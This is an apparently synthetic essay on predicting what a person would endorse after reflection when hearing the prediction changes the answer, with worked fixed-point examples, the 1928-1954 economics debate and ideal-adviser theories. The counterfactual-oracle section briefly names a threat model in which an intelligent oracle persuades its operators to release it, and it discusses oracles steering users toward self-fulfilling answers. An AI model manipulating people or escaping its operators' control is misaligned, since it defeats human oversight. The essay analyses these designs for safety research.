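# What a person would endorse after reflection when the prediction itself changes the answer

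## How telling someone a prediction can change what they conclude

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give something after thinking about it for longer, with more information and fewer errors. Some proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, aim for it because what people ask for on the spot can rest on a mistake. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. If the helper hands over box A, she follows Fred's decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred wants in the fuller sense, which is box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

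Questions about a powerful AI system are harder than the one about boxes. Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he had a view, and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Some of his present wishes are still relevant (he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips), so a designer can aim for the conclusions Fred would reach instead of trying to write down the right values in advance. Yudkowsky proposed doing this for humankind as a whole, and acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. According to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, people often use the name for the idealized wants of a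 single person too. Both versions require a prediction, because nobody has done the reflecting yet.

Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't move the diamond, but telling him a prediction of his own future opinion can change that opinion, because he may hear it while he is still making up his mind and then has one more thing to take into account. In this report, an announcement means telling a person a prediction of where their own reflection will end. An AI system could avoid announcements by keeping its predictions to itself, but the person may ask for them, or the system's builders may want the person's consent before it acts. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has strayed from the present Fred by whether Fred would readily agree with it if someone explained it to him, and thinks a human helper should go no further than that. Anyone who runs this check on the real Fred has to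 tell him something about where his reflection is heading.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Take Maya, who will spend a year reflecting on whether to give away half her income. At the start of the year a predictor can tell her that she will endorse the plan, tell her that she will reject it, or say nothing. A verdict is self-consistent if it is still correct after Maya has heard it. What she concludes after hearing each of the two verdicts can combine in four ways:

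| Pattern | Maya hears "you will endorse it" | Maya hears "you will reject it" | Maya hears nothing | Self-consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, in favor | endorses | endorses | endorses or rejects | one: "endorse" |
| Constant, against | rejects | rejects | endorses or rejects | one: "reject" |
| Self-fulfilling | endorses | rejects | endorses or rejects | two |
| Self-defeating | rejects | endorses | endorses or rejects | none |

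Maya could show any of these patterns without being foolish. If she thinks the predictor knows her well, then the news that a year of thought would persuade her to give is some evidence that the case for giving is good. She may reasonably lean toward giving from the first day, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. She might equally suspect that a conclusion so easy to foresee comes from habit or upbringing and push against it, which makes the prediction self-defeating.

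Yudkowsky's essay contains a self-defeating case. Among the things that can go wrong when one extrapolates a person's wishes, he lists "muddle", which covers self-contradiction and situations where the person objects whatever happens. For example, if you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, but if you did not get one you would complain indignantly that you had wanted it. The trigger here is the banana's arrival, while Maya's is a sentence about her future, but in both cases each of the two available answers produces the reaction that makes it wrong. Yudkowsky separates muddle from "spread", which is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. When muddle and spread grow too large, he advises that the AI should not guess but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way.

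The table leaves the outcome under silence open in every row. This matters most in the two constant rows, where the person reaches the same conclusion whichever prediction she hears. Suppose that Maya, left alone, would let the subject drift for a year and then reject the plan, but that any forecast, favorable or not, would irritate her into reviewing her accounts and the charities' records, after which she would endorse it. "You will endorse it" is then the only self-consistent verdict, but it is the opposite of her unannounced outcome, the conclusion she would reach if nobody ever showed her a prediction. A predictor can therefore find the only verdict that remains true once Maya hears it and still learn nothing about what she would have concluded on her own.

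### From verdicts to probabilities

A forecast of a year's thinking will seldom be certain, so suppose the predictor announces a probability p that Maya will endorse the plan. Her reaction function g gives the probability that she really does endorse it once she has heard p. For Maya, let it be

g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³),

and let her probability be 0.4 if she hears nothing. The numbers are made up, and how far real people move is a matter for experiment. The shape is a plausible one, though. Maya leans toward whatever she hears, she responds most strongly to announcements near the middle, and even a flat assurance leaves a one-in-ten chance that she goes the other way.

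| Announced probability p | Resulting probability g(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.183 |
| 0.4 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.618 |
| 0.8 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 0.900 |

The row for 0.4 is the smallest example of the difficulty. Maya has a 0.4 chance of endorsing the plan if she hears no prediction. The predictor knows this and tells her, which lowers her chance to 0.382, so the 0.4 figure is now slightly too high.

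A self-consistent outcome, or fixed point, is an announcement for which this does not happen, so that g(p) = p. To find Maya's, set 0.1 + 2.4p² − 1.6p³ equal to p and rearrange:

1.6p³ − 2.4p² + p − 0.1 = 0.

One solution is p = 0.5, as the table shows. Dividing out the factor (p − 0.5) leaves 1.6p² − 1.6p + 0.2 = 0, or p² − p + 0.125 = 0, whose solutions are (1 ± √0.5)/2. Maya therefore has three fixed points, at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. The predictor can tell her that she will probably reject the plan, that she is equally likely to endorse or reject it, or that she will probably endorse it, and each prediction will still be correct after she hears it.

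The three differ in what happens near them. Suppose the predictor drafts an announcement, works out how Maya would react to it, puts the resulting probability in place of the draft and goes round again. Maya hears nothing while this goes on; the repetition takes place in the predictor's calculations. (It could also take place in the world, if the predictor dealt with a long line of people like Maya and corrected each forecast by the last result.) Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope of g there. The slope is

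g′(p) = 4.8p(1 − p),

which comes to 0.6 at 0.146, 1.2 at 0.5, and 0.6 again at 0.854. At the outer points a small error shrinks by about two fifths per round, so both are stable: a disturbed draft returns to them. At 0.5 an error grows by a fifth each time. A draft of 0.49 becomes 0.488 and keeps falling.

Predictions that start below 0.5 move toward 0.146, and those that start above it move toward 0.854. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the stable points, and 0.5 is the border between them. Maya's unannounced 0.4 is in the lower basin. If a predictor starts there and keeps correcting for her reaction, its prediction passes through 0.382, 0.361, 0.337 and 0.311 on its way to 0.146. The predictor ends up telling Maya that she will very likely say no, although the question was fairly open at the start.

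An unstable prediction can still be accurate. If the predictor speaks to Maya only once, announcing 0.5 is exactly as correct as announcing either of the other two values, and a small error matters less. Announcing 0.51 by mistake gives 0.512, a miss of 0.002, while the same upward error from 0.146 gives a miss about twice as large. The middle point is unstable only when the predictor repeatedly corrects the forecast, because the corrections move it away from 0.5.

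Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works through a lopsided version. A founder asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much funding she gets and how hard everyone works. Three answers are accurate once the oracle gives them: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with slopes of about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. The baseline with no information is 0.4, as it is for Maya, but here the lower basin extends up to 0.8. An oracle that started from 0.7 and repeatedly corrected for the reaction would therefore arrive at 0.1.

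Heitzig holds that requiring self-consistency usually leaves several possible answers, but whether it does depends on how strongly people react to the prediction. From one fixed point to another, the function g rises exactly as much as p, so its slope must reach 1 somewhere between them. If the slope stays below 1 everywhere, there can be only one fixed point. Suppose Maya gives the predictor half the credence she did before, so that her probability is always midway between 0.4 and the old g(p). The slope then never exceeds 0.6, and there is one fixed point instead of three. It is at about 0.379, close to what she would have concluded alone.

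Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. If a recommendation system predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it. If a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers may fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an analogous condition for stability when engineers keep retraining a model on data that the model has affected. Retraining converges on one stable point if changing the model shifts the data only mildly, relative to how sharply error rises away from the best model. The theorem does not guarantee convergence when the feedback is stronger.

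### The debate of 1928 to 1954

Economists met this problem in business forecasting, where they first asked whether a self-consistent prediction could exist at all. In a 1928 book, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that a widely accepted economic forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought the paradox was insoluble, and worse with more than two people.

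The worry is that correcting a forecast for the public's reaction leads to a regress. The forecaster publishes a corrected figure, people react to it and falsify it, and so on without end. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later described the regress this way in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. Suppose Maya's reactions are reversed, so that announcing p makes her probability g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8(3p² − 2p³). Announcing 0.854 makes her probability 0.146, and correcting the forecast to 0.146 makes it 0.854. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 and keeps correcting ends up alternating between those two figures forever. But announcing 0.5 makes her probability exactly 0.5. People were wrong to conclude from the regress that there is no right prediction, because repeated correction is a poor way to find one.

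Morgenstern was concerned with self-defeating forecasts, but the sociologist Robert Merton made self-fulfilling ones famous. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Merton observes that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, whereas a rumor that a bank is insolvent affects whether it is solvent. He mentions the self-defeating kind, which he calls the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

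Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false to begin with. This fits the bank, which had money in its vaults, but it fits Maya less well, since she has no finished opinion at the start of the year for a forecast to misdescribe. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes her case better, because it allows the belief to be either false or merely arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. It also requires that at least some of those involved misread the causation and think the belief reflected the facts all along. Maya could easily make this mistake if she is told 0.854, endorses the plan, and concludes that the predictor had detected an opinion she already held.

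This misreading can mislead anyone who judges a predictor by its record. Merton remarks that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start. If a predictor told a thousand people like Maya 0.854, about 854 of them would endorse the plan, and if it told them 0.146, about 146 would. Both predictions would look perfectly calibrated, but neither record would show that about 400 would have endorsed the plan without hearing a prediction. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reaches a similar result for groups whose members all do what they expect the others to do. If the members fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster needs their trust but doesn't need to know what they would otherwise have done.

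Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls that swing the vote, answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret and which affect nothing, from public ones, which people hear and can act on. Both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with what the forecaster announces. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous function from a closed ball into itself maps at least one point to itself.

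For a single probability, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, school calculus is enough. In a square with the announcement along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of g starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on the right edge at or below it, because none is above 1. A continuous curve between those points must meet the diagonal somewhere. Maya's curve starts 0.1 above it and ends 0.1 below.

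The argument depends on continuity, which yes-or-no verdicts lack. The self-defeating row of the table has no fixed point because there is nothing between "endorse" and "reject". The astronomer John D. Barrow made this objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. He argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices, so Simon had not refuted the arguments against self-consistent prediction. Barrow is right about verdicts. Predicting a probability instead avoids the objection if the person's chance of endorsing changes smoothly with the number she hears, as the contrarian Maya's does. It doesn't help if she reacts to a threshold. For example, someone who always rejects when told 0.5 or more, and always endorses when told less, has no self-consistent probability either.

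Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since shown that forecasters don't need continuity if they can randomize their announcements and accuracy means agreement on average over many cases. With many people of the threshold type, a predictor could toss a coin for each person to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. Half of them would endorse, and the average announcement would be one half. The result holds for populations, but it is of little use for any one of these people, each of whom heard a number close to even odds and then did something entirely predictable. Perdomo himself notes that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

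The 1954 proofs are also limited because they establish that a correct public prediction exists but give no efficient way to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct prediction, as with the half-trusting Maya. The proofs' conditions also do not hold everywhere in economics. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

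Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous curve meets the diagonal at least once, but the curve may meet it many times. This seems not to have troubled Grunberg and Modigliani much, since one correct forecast was enough to refute the claim that public forecasts must always fail. They conclude, in a passage that Rochberg (1967) reproduces in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, that the main difficulties of social prediction turn out to be those of private prediction. That looks wrong for someone trying to work out what Maya would endorse on reflection. Even with a perfect private forecast, 0.4, and perfect knowledge of how she would react to any announcement, the predictor has three different numbers it could truthfully tell her, none of which is 0.4, and it still does not know which of the four describes what she would endorse.

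## First view: the target is what the person would conclude if never told

On the first view, 0.4 is the number that describes what Maya would endorse, because it is her probability of endorsing the plan if nobody ever shows her a prediction. The other three numbers describe how she behaves after she has been shown one, which this view treats as a different subject.

Every person has exactly one unannounced outcome. Maya has three self-consistent outcomes and the person who reacts to a threshold has none, but each of them has some probability of endorsing the plan if left alone. The predictor also cannot change that probability by what it says. Suppose a charity that hopes for Maya's money has built the predictor. If any self-consistent prediction counted as correct, the charity could have it announce 0.854 instead of 0.146 and keep an equally good record. If the target is 0.4, announcing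 0.854 is a mistake. The 0.4 comes from considerations that Maya would have found and weighed for herself. Someone building an AI system to act on her values presumably cares much more about those considerations than about how far she defers to forecasts.

### Advice from a better-informed self

The idea has precursors in moral philosophy's ideal-adviser theories, according to which what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's own body, mind, history and surroundings. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him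 worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

David Lewis put the idea more generally in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989), which defines values as exactly those things that we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions for valuing. In the symposium where that paper first appeared, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith defends a similar theory of moral rightness. One question Lewis raises about his definition is which conditions are ideal. The first view can be read as a partial answer, that conditions are ideal only if nobody has told the person how their reflection will end.

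Railton's theory suggests a reason for that answer, although he was not writing about predictors. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. Similarly, he says, a perfectly informed physicist would assign the right probability to a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate, but the physicist's opinion doesn't make it decay. If reflection is likewise a way of measuring something that is already there, a forecast of the result interferes with the measurement, so it makes sense to keep the forecast from the person.

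Railton admits that his own procedure interferes too. Giving people the information they need for an ideal judgment may, he writes in a footnote, "alter the phenomenon we wish to observe", and even asking people about their preferences tends to change what they report. Withholding the prediction prevents only the interference that comes from hearing it. Railton doesn't see these effects as a reason for skepticism, but he thinks they call for a "perturbation theory", an account of how much each kind of interference matters.

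He is also less sure than the first view requires that there is a single answer. A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several things would be equally best for A. His hope for a definite answer rests partly on the assumption that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". Maya's 0.4 could reflect the effect of that order. She might endorse the plan if she happens to read about the charities before she talks to her accountant, and reject it otherwise. The first view would then give the predictor a probability without settling on one conclusion for Maya, and someone would still have to decide what an AI system should do for a person who has a 40% chance of approving.

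### The counterfactual oracle

It is hard to train a system to predict what people would do if never told the prediction, because the people who ask usually are told. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way around this, called the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed it for a different problem. They wanted to stop a very intelligent oracle from talking its operators into releasing it, and they assumed that at least one answer it could give would succeed.

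Suppose many people like Maya consult such an oracle. For each person, the oracle writes down a number, o, and a random device then decides whether the person will see it. Nearly always the person will, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. The person then reflects for a year without it, an automatic system records the conclusion, and the oracle gets a reward that depends on how close o was to that conclusion.

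The reward has to follow a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting scores best as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. A common one is minus the squared error. With an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle's expected reward for answering o is

−0.01 × [0.4(1 − o)² + 0.6o²] = −0.01 × [(o − 0.4)² + 0.24],

because in the cases that count, Maya endorses the plan with probability 0.4 and rejects it with probability 0.6. This is highest at o = 0.4. A different answer would change what she does in the other 99 cases out of a hundred, but the oracle earns nothing from those, so it gains nothing by steering her. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) pictures the design as two copies of the world. The answer affects people in the actual copy, and the reward comes only from the other one, where nobody reads it.

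Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small scale by training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the public saw it, a company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would have made 6 on its own therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. (The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5.) With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. This is how the design should behave, because the network learned to predict what each company would make if nobody saw the prediction, and publishing that prediction changed the profits of nearly every company.

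The method works only for questions that someone can settle when the oracle's answer is erased. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody gives the treatment while the answer is hidden. For Maya, this means waiting a year. For Fred, the hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's essay, it would mean years of schooling. No real person reflects with all the relevant information and without mistakes, so erasures can train an oracle only on what people conclude after ordinary, unaided thought, and any prediction about idealized thought is an extrapolation from that.

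*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so nobody in the real world has to go without an answer. But the result then depends on the model being right about a situation it never observes. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes describe a related danger with oracles that predict imaginary worlds. Since nobody can check such a world from outside, training may favor a version that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

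### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a forecaster can disclose a forecast without changing the answer it predicts, by attaching the right condition to it.

Their example is a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and do nothing otherwise. With distancing there are few cases, and without it there are many. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct. The forecaster does better by predicting what follows from each choice, saying that there will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it. The officials then choose distancing, and few cases follow, as predicted. This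 forecast is correct because it affects which choice the officials make but not what follows from either choice.

Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if, once the condition is given, the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. A forecaster who knows only a diagram of what influences what can use their Theorem 1 to tell when this is guaranteed. A correct conditional forecast is certain to exist, in every situation that fits the diagram, if and only if the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. The condition separates them if it carries all of the forecast's influence on the outcome and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. Without separation, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but the diagram cannot guarantee it.

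Both requirements are hard to meet for Maya. Suppose the predictor tells her that she has a 70% chance of endorsing the plan if she reviews the charities' records and a 20% chance if she doesn't. This works if the prediction affects her only by changing whether she reviews them. But it may also affect how she thinks about the records as she reads. She may skim the weak parts because she expects to be persuaded, or look for faults because she dislikes being predictable.

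The other requirement can fail even if the prediction has no such effect. Suppose half the people in Maya's position are keen and half are wary. Keen people review the records whatever the forecast, and 80% of them endorse the plan. Wary people review the records only after an encouraging forecast, and 20% of them endorse it. Reading the records changes nobody's mind. After a discouraging forecast, only keen people review the records, so 80% of reviewers endorse the plan. After an encouraging forecast, half the reviewers are keen and half are wary, so 50% endorse it. The correct percentage to give after "if you review the records" therefore depends on the forecast, because temperament influences both who reviews the records and what they conclude.

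The condition could also include Maya's temperament, her mood, the arguments she considers and the weight she gives each. But the closer it comes to including everything the prediction could affect, the less she learns from the forecast. If it included everything, the forecast would be only that Maya will endorse the plan if her thinking leads her to endorse it. Conditional forecasts seem most useful when a prediction affects the answer mainly through some outward step, such as whether Maya meets the charity's staff, and least useful when it does so by changing how an argument strikes her.

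The first view shares another difficulty with the officials' case. Once the officials have chosen distancing, nobody will see what would have happened without it. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish being right about conditions that can still occur from being right about those that can't. As soon as Maya hears "If you had heard nothing, your chance would have been 0.4," the statement is about a condition that can no longer occur. A record of other people who heard nothing can support it, but nothing Maya does afterwards can confirm it.

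### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig argues that people should not ask an oracle such questions. Once they have read the answer, the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and they knew when they asked that it would be. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world that the reader isn't in. When Maya hears 0.4, her probability falls to 0.382. The drop is larger in Heitzig's startup example, where the founder's chance of success falls from 0.4 to about 0.31 once she and her investors hear the 0.4. If she takes out a loan because of the 0.4, she makes a mistake that the oracle could have prevented.

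A defender of the first view can grant all this and reply that the target is meant to guide action, not to predict what happens next. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want predictions that will turn out false. For example, a flood forecast may assume that a town builds no barrier. If the town reads the forecast, builds one and stays dry, it was still right to consult the forecast. Similarly, an AI system could treat 0.4 as the measure of Maya's support for the plan even if her probability changes when she hears that number.

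This seems a good reply for a system that acts without telling Maya anything, but it is weaker if the system has to ask for her consent. Yudkowsky's test of an extrapolation was whether the present person would readily agree with it after hearing it explained, but the system predicted the conclusion of someone who hadn't heard the explanation. If the Maya who was never told would approve of something and the real Maya, now informed, says no, the first view alone doesn't settle which of them the system should obey.

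The reply also assumes that a person left alone reflects at least as well as one who has heard a prediction. This is false in the case where Maya would stop thinking about the subject unless a forecast irritated her into checking the records. If reflective endorsement is the standard, the conclusion she would reach after hearing a forecast is the better guide, because she would have thought harder and known more. The first view would still use the conclusion she would reach without one.

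The natural repair is to ask what Maya would conclude if she checked the records and heard no forecast. Most defenders would probably want this, since nobody thinks that a year of neglect counts as reflection. But the target then depends mostly on a description of good reflection and only slightly on the absence of a forecast. Defenders have to get that description from somewhere else and write it into the "if" clause.

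### The conditional fallacy

The "if" clause can lead to what the philosopher Robert Shope called the conditional fallacy in 1978. The fallacy is to explain a fact about something by what would be true under certain conditions, while overlooking that bringing about those conditions could change the fact. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, gives the standard example. An ignorant person often has good reason to look for information, but a fully informed version of that person already has it all and has no desire to look for more. If our reasons were whatever our fully informed selves would want for themselves, nobody would ever have a reason to find anything out.

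Railton and Smith avoid this by making the ideal self an adviser instead of a model to copy. Tubert explains the difference with Smith's version of an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent. An adviser who knew this would tell her to leave the court and calm down. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* attributes a similar move to the philosopher David Sobel, who worries that idealizing people can remove or change reasons they have only because they aren't ideal.

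Withholding a prediction can exclude reasons in the same way. If Maya hears that she will very probably reject the plan, she has a reason to ask herself whether she has merely been putting the subject off. The conclusion she would reach without hearing the prediction doesn't take that reason into account.

Defenders of the first view could use the same remedy and let the Maya who is never told the forecast advise the Maya who has heard it. To advise her well, the adviser would have to know what she heard. Suppose she heard "your better-informed self would advise you to give". The adviser then learns a prediction of her own advice, so she is no longer a Maya who was never told. Her advice may depend on the prediction, and the predictor must again find a statement that remains true after it is made. Defenders can keep the adviser ignorant of the forecast, but then she is advising someone in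 a slightly different position from the real Maya's.

How much it matters that the adviser hasn't heard the prediction depends on the question. A prediction has little to do with the merits of giving away half an income, so the adviser loses little by not knowing it. But if Maya is deciding how far to let predictors guide her life, what they predict about her is a good part of what the adviser needs to consider.

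Tubert argues that the adviser should take as given those of the actual person's desires that do not rest on others, like a sudden craving for pickles, and leave the rest open to correction. She takes an example of a correctable desire from Bernard Williams, in which a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he wants gin, but the glass contains petrol. Under Tubert's rule, if a forecast makes Maya lean toward giving because she overrates the predictor, the adviser can correct the mistake, and her leaning should then disappear. But if the forecast leaves her with a new desire to give that rests on nothing else, the adviser has to accept it as part of her circumstances.

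### Which silence?

"If never told" can mean that a prediction exists and Maya doesn't see it, or that nobody has made one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design uses the first meaning. In an erased case, Maya has asked for a prediction and knows that the oracle has made one, but she gets a blank. Because the erasure is random, she learns nothing about herself from the blank. But knowing that the prediction exists may still change how she thinks. She might want to prove it wrong, or feel that the matter is already decided. Experimenters have begun to test whether people react to AI predictions that they cannot see. If they do, the oracle's 0.4 is the probability for someone who knows that a machine has predicted her answer, and it could differ from her probability if no prediction had been made.

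Rubi and Johannes consider several versions of that other world. If the oracle doesn't exist there, people still want their question answered and have a strong incentive to build another one. The predictor could assume that nobody can build oracles, but that world may be too unlike ours to be useful. For example, they say a world without AI systems might still produce some AI safety research, but it would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. They also suggest replacing the real oracle with a simpler one that gives out a fixed set of probabilities whatever happens. People in the imagined world would then have something to consult, but Maya would be reacting to the substitute's number instead of reaching her conclusion without a prediction.

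Only the hidden prediction gives a known way to train the oracle, because a designer can hide answers at random but cannot randomly place some users in a world where oracles are impossible. Even so, an answer is hard to keep hidden, because people who get a blank are likely to ask again, perhaps in other words. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first could anticipate this. If the second oracle tells Maya 0.4, her probability becomes 0.382, and the first oracle is then rewarded for answering 0.382.

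The same thing happens without any carelessness if several companies run oracles. Suppose Maya consults two counterfactual oracles from different companies. Each oracle answers as if its own prediction will stay hidden, but has to allow for Maya seeing the other one. If both predict 0.4, both are wrong by their own standard, because Maya's probability is 0.382 once she sees the other company's prediction of 0.4. If one oracle corrects its answer to 0.382, the other has to correct for that, and the answers keep falling. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a group of counterfactual oracles can end up searching for fixed points as an ordinary oracle would. In Maya's case, the two oracles are both right only if they both predict 0.146, both predict 0.5 or both predict 0.854.

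## Second view: the target is one self-consistent conclusion, picked by a principle

The two companies' oracles end up at a self-consistent prediction, although nobody designed them to look for one. On the second view, designers should aim from the start for a conclusion that Maya will still reach after hearing that she will reach it. If several conclusions meet that condition, the designers pick one using a principle laid down in advance.

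The case for this view starts from the fact that a prediction is hard to keep secret. An AI system that acts on what it expects Maya to endorse reveals that expectation by acting. If it starts moving her money toward charities in March, she can work out then what it thinks she will conclude in December. If it asks for her consent, it has to tell her what it expects. Either way she learns the prediction, and 0.4 is no longer her probability, whereas a self-consistent prediction stays true after she learns it.

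The system also has to act, either giving the money away or not, and a list of three numbers doesn't settle which. John Nash combined these two demands in 1950 when he introduced his equilibrium concept for games. In a passage that van Damme (2002) quotes in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Nash reasons that a rational prediction should be unique, the players should be able to use it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to depart from it.

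Another argument starts from the definition of reflective endorsement as what Maya would approve of with more information. A correct forecast of her own conclusion is information. If she is to have all the information, she must have the forecast too, and then she can only reach a conclusion that agrees with it. Defenders of the first view will reply that the forecast is information about Maya, not about the charities. That reply is fair if the predictor knew nothing about the charities, but less so if the predictor had studied them.

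The second view also gives a sensible result for the version of Maya who neglects the subject unless a forecast irritates her into checking the records. Her only self-consistent verdict is "endorse", which is also the conclusion she reaches after checking them. This is partly luck, because if hearing a forecast instead made her stop reading and fall back on habit, her only self-consistent verdict would be her least considered one.

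### Four rules

The second view needs a selection rule only when a person has more than one fixed point. Maya has three. The founder in Heitzig's startup example also has three, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with a baseline of 0.4. At least four rules could pick one of the three.

| Rule | Maya | Startup founder |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed point nearest the unannounced outcome | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The stable point that repeated prediction and reaction reach from the unannounced outcome | 0.146 | 0.1 |
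| The stable point with the widest basin | tie between 0.146 and 0.854 | 0.1 |
| The fixed point the person would most want to be true | depends on when one asks her | presumably 0.9 |

The three rules that ignore the founder's wishes all give 0.1, the outcome she would like least. In Maya's case, no two rules clearly give the same answer.

The case for the nearest fixed point is that announcing it moves Maya's probability least. Announcing 0.5 moves it by 0.1 from where it would have been, while announcing 0.146 moves it by about 0.25 and 0.854 by about 0.45. The instability of 0.5 matters little if the predictor speaks only once. A worse problem is that a slight change in Maya can abruptly change the nearest point. Suppose she gives the predictor a share w of the credence assumed so far, so that her probability after hearing p is (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × g(p).

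| Share of credence w | Self-consistent outcomes | Nearest to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| 90% | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 95% | 0.180, 0.536, 0.784 | 0.536 |
| 100% | 0.146, 0.5, 0.854 | 0.5 |

At 90% she has a single self-consistent outcome, and she will probably reject the plan. At 95% the nearest self-consistent outcome is on the other side of even odds. Her view of the charities has not changed, and it would be odd for a small increase in her trust of a machine to turn "probably not" into "slightly more likely than not".

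### Following the corrections from 0.4

Repeated prediction and reaction avoid that jump. If the predictor starts from 0.4 and keeps correcting, it arrives at 0.217 for the Maya with 90% credence, 0.180 for the one with 95%, and 0.146 for the one with full credence. But the result is sensitive to the starting point. If the unannounced outcome for the Maya with full credence were 0.49 instead of 0.4, the corrections would still lead to 0.146, but from 0.51 they would lead to 0.854. These two series of predictions separate slowly at first, reaching about 0.44 and 0.56 after ten rounds and about 0.23 and 0.77 after twenty.

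A predictor would find it very hard to tell these two starting points apart. To show with 95% confidence that a true rate of 0.49 is below one half, it would need records of roughly 10,000 people like Maya, each left alone for a year. Even with perfect records, it is hard to believe that such a small difference in what people would conclude alone should decide between "probably reject" and "probably endorse".

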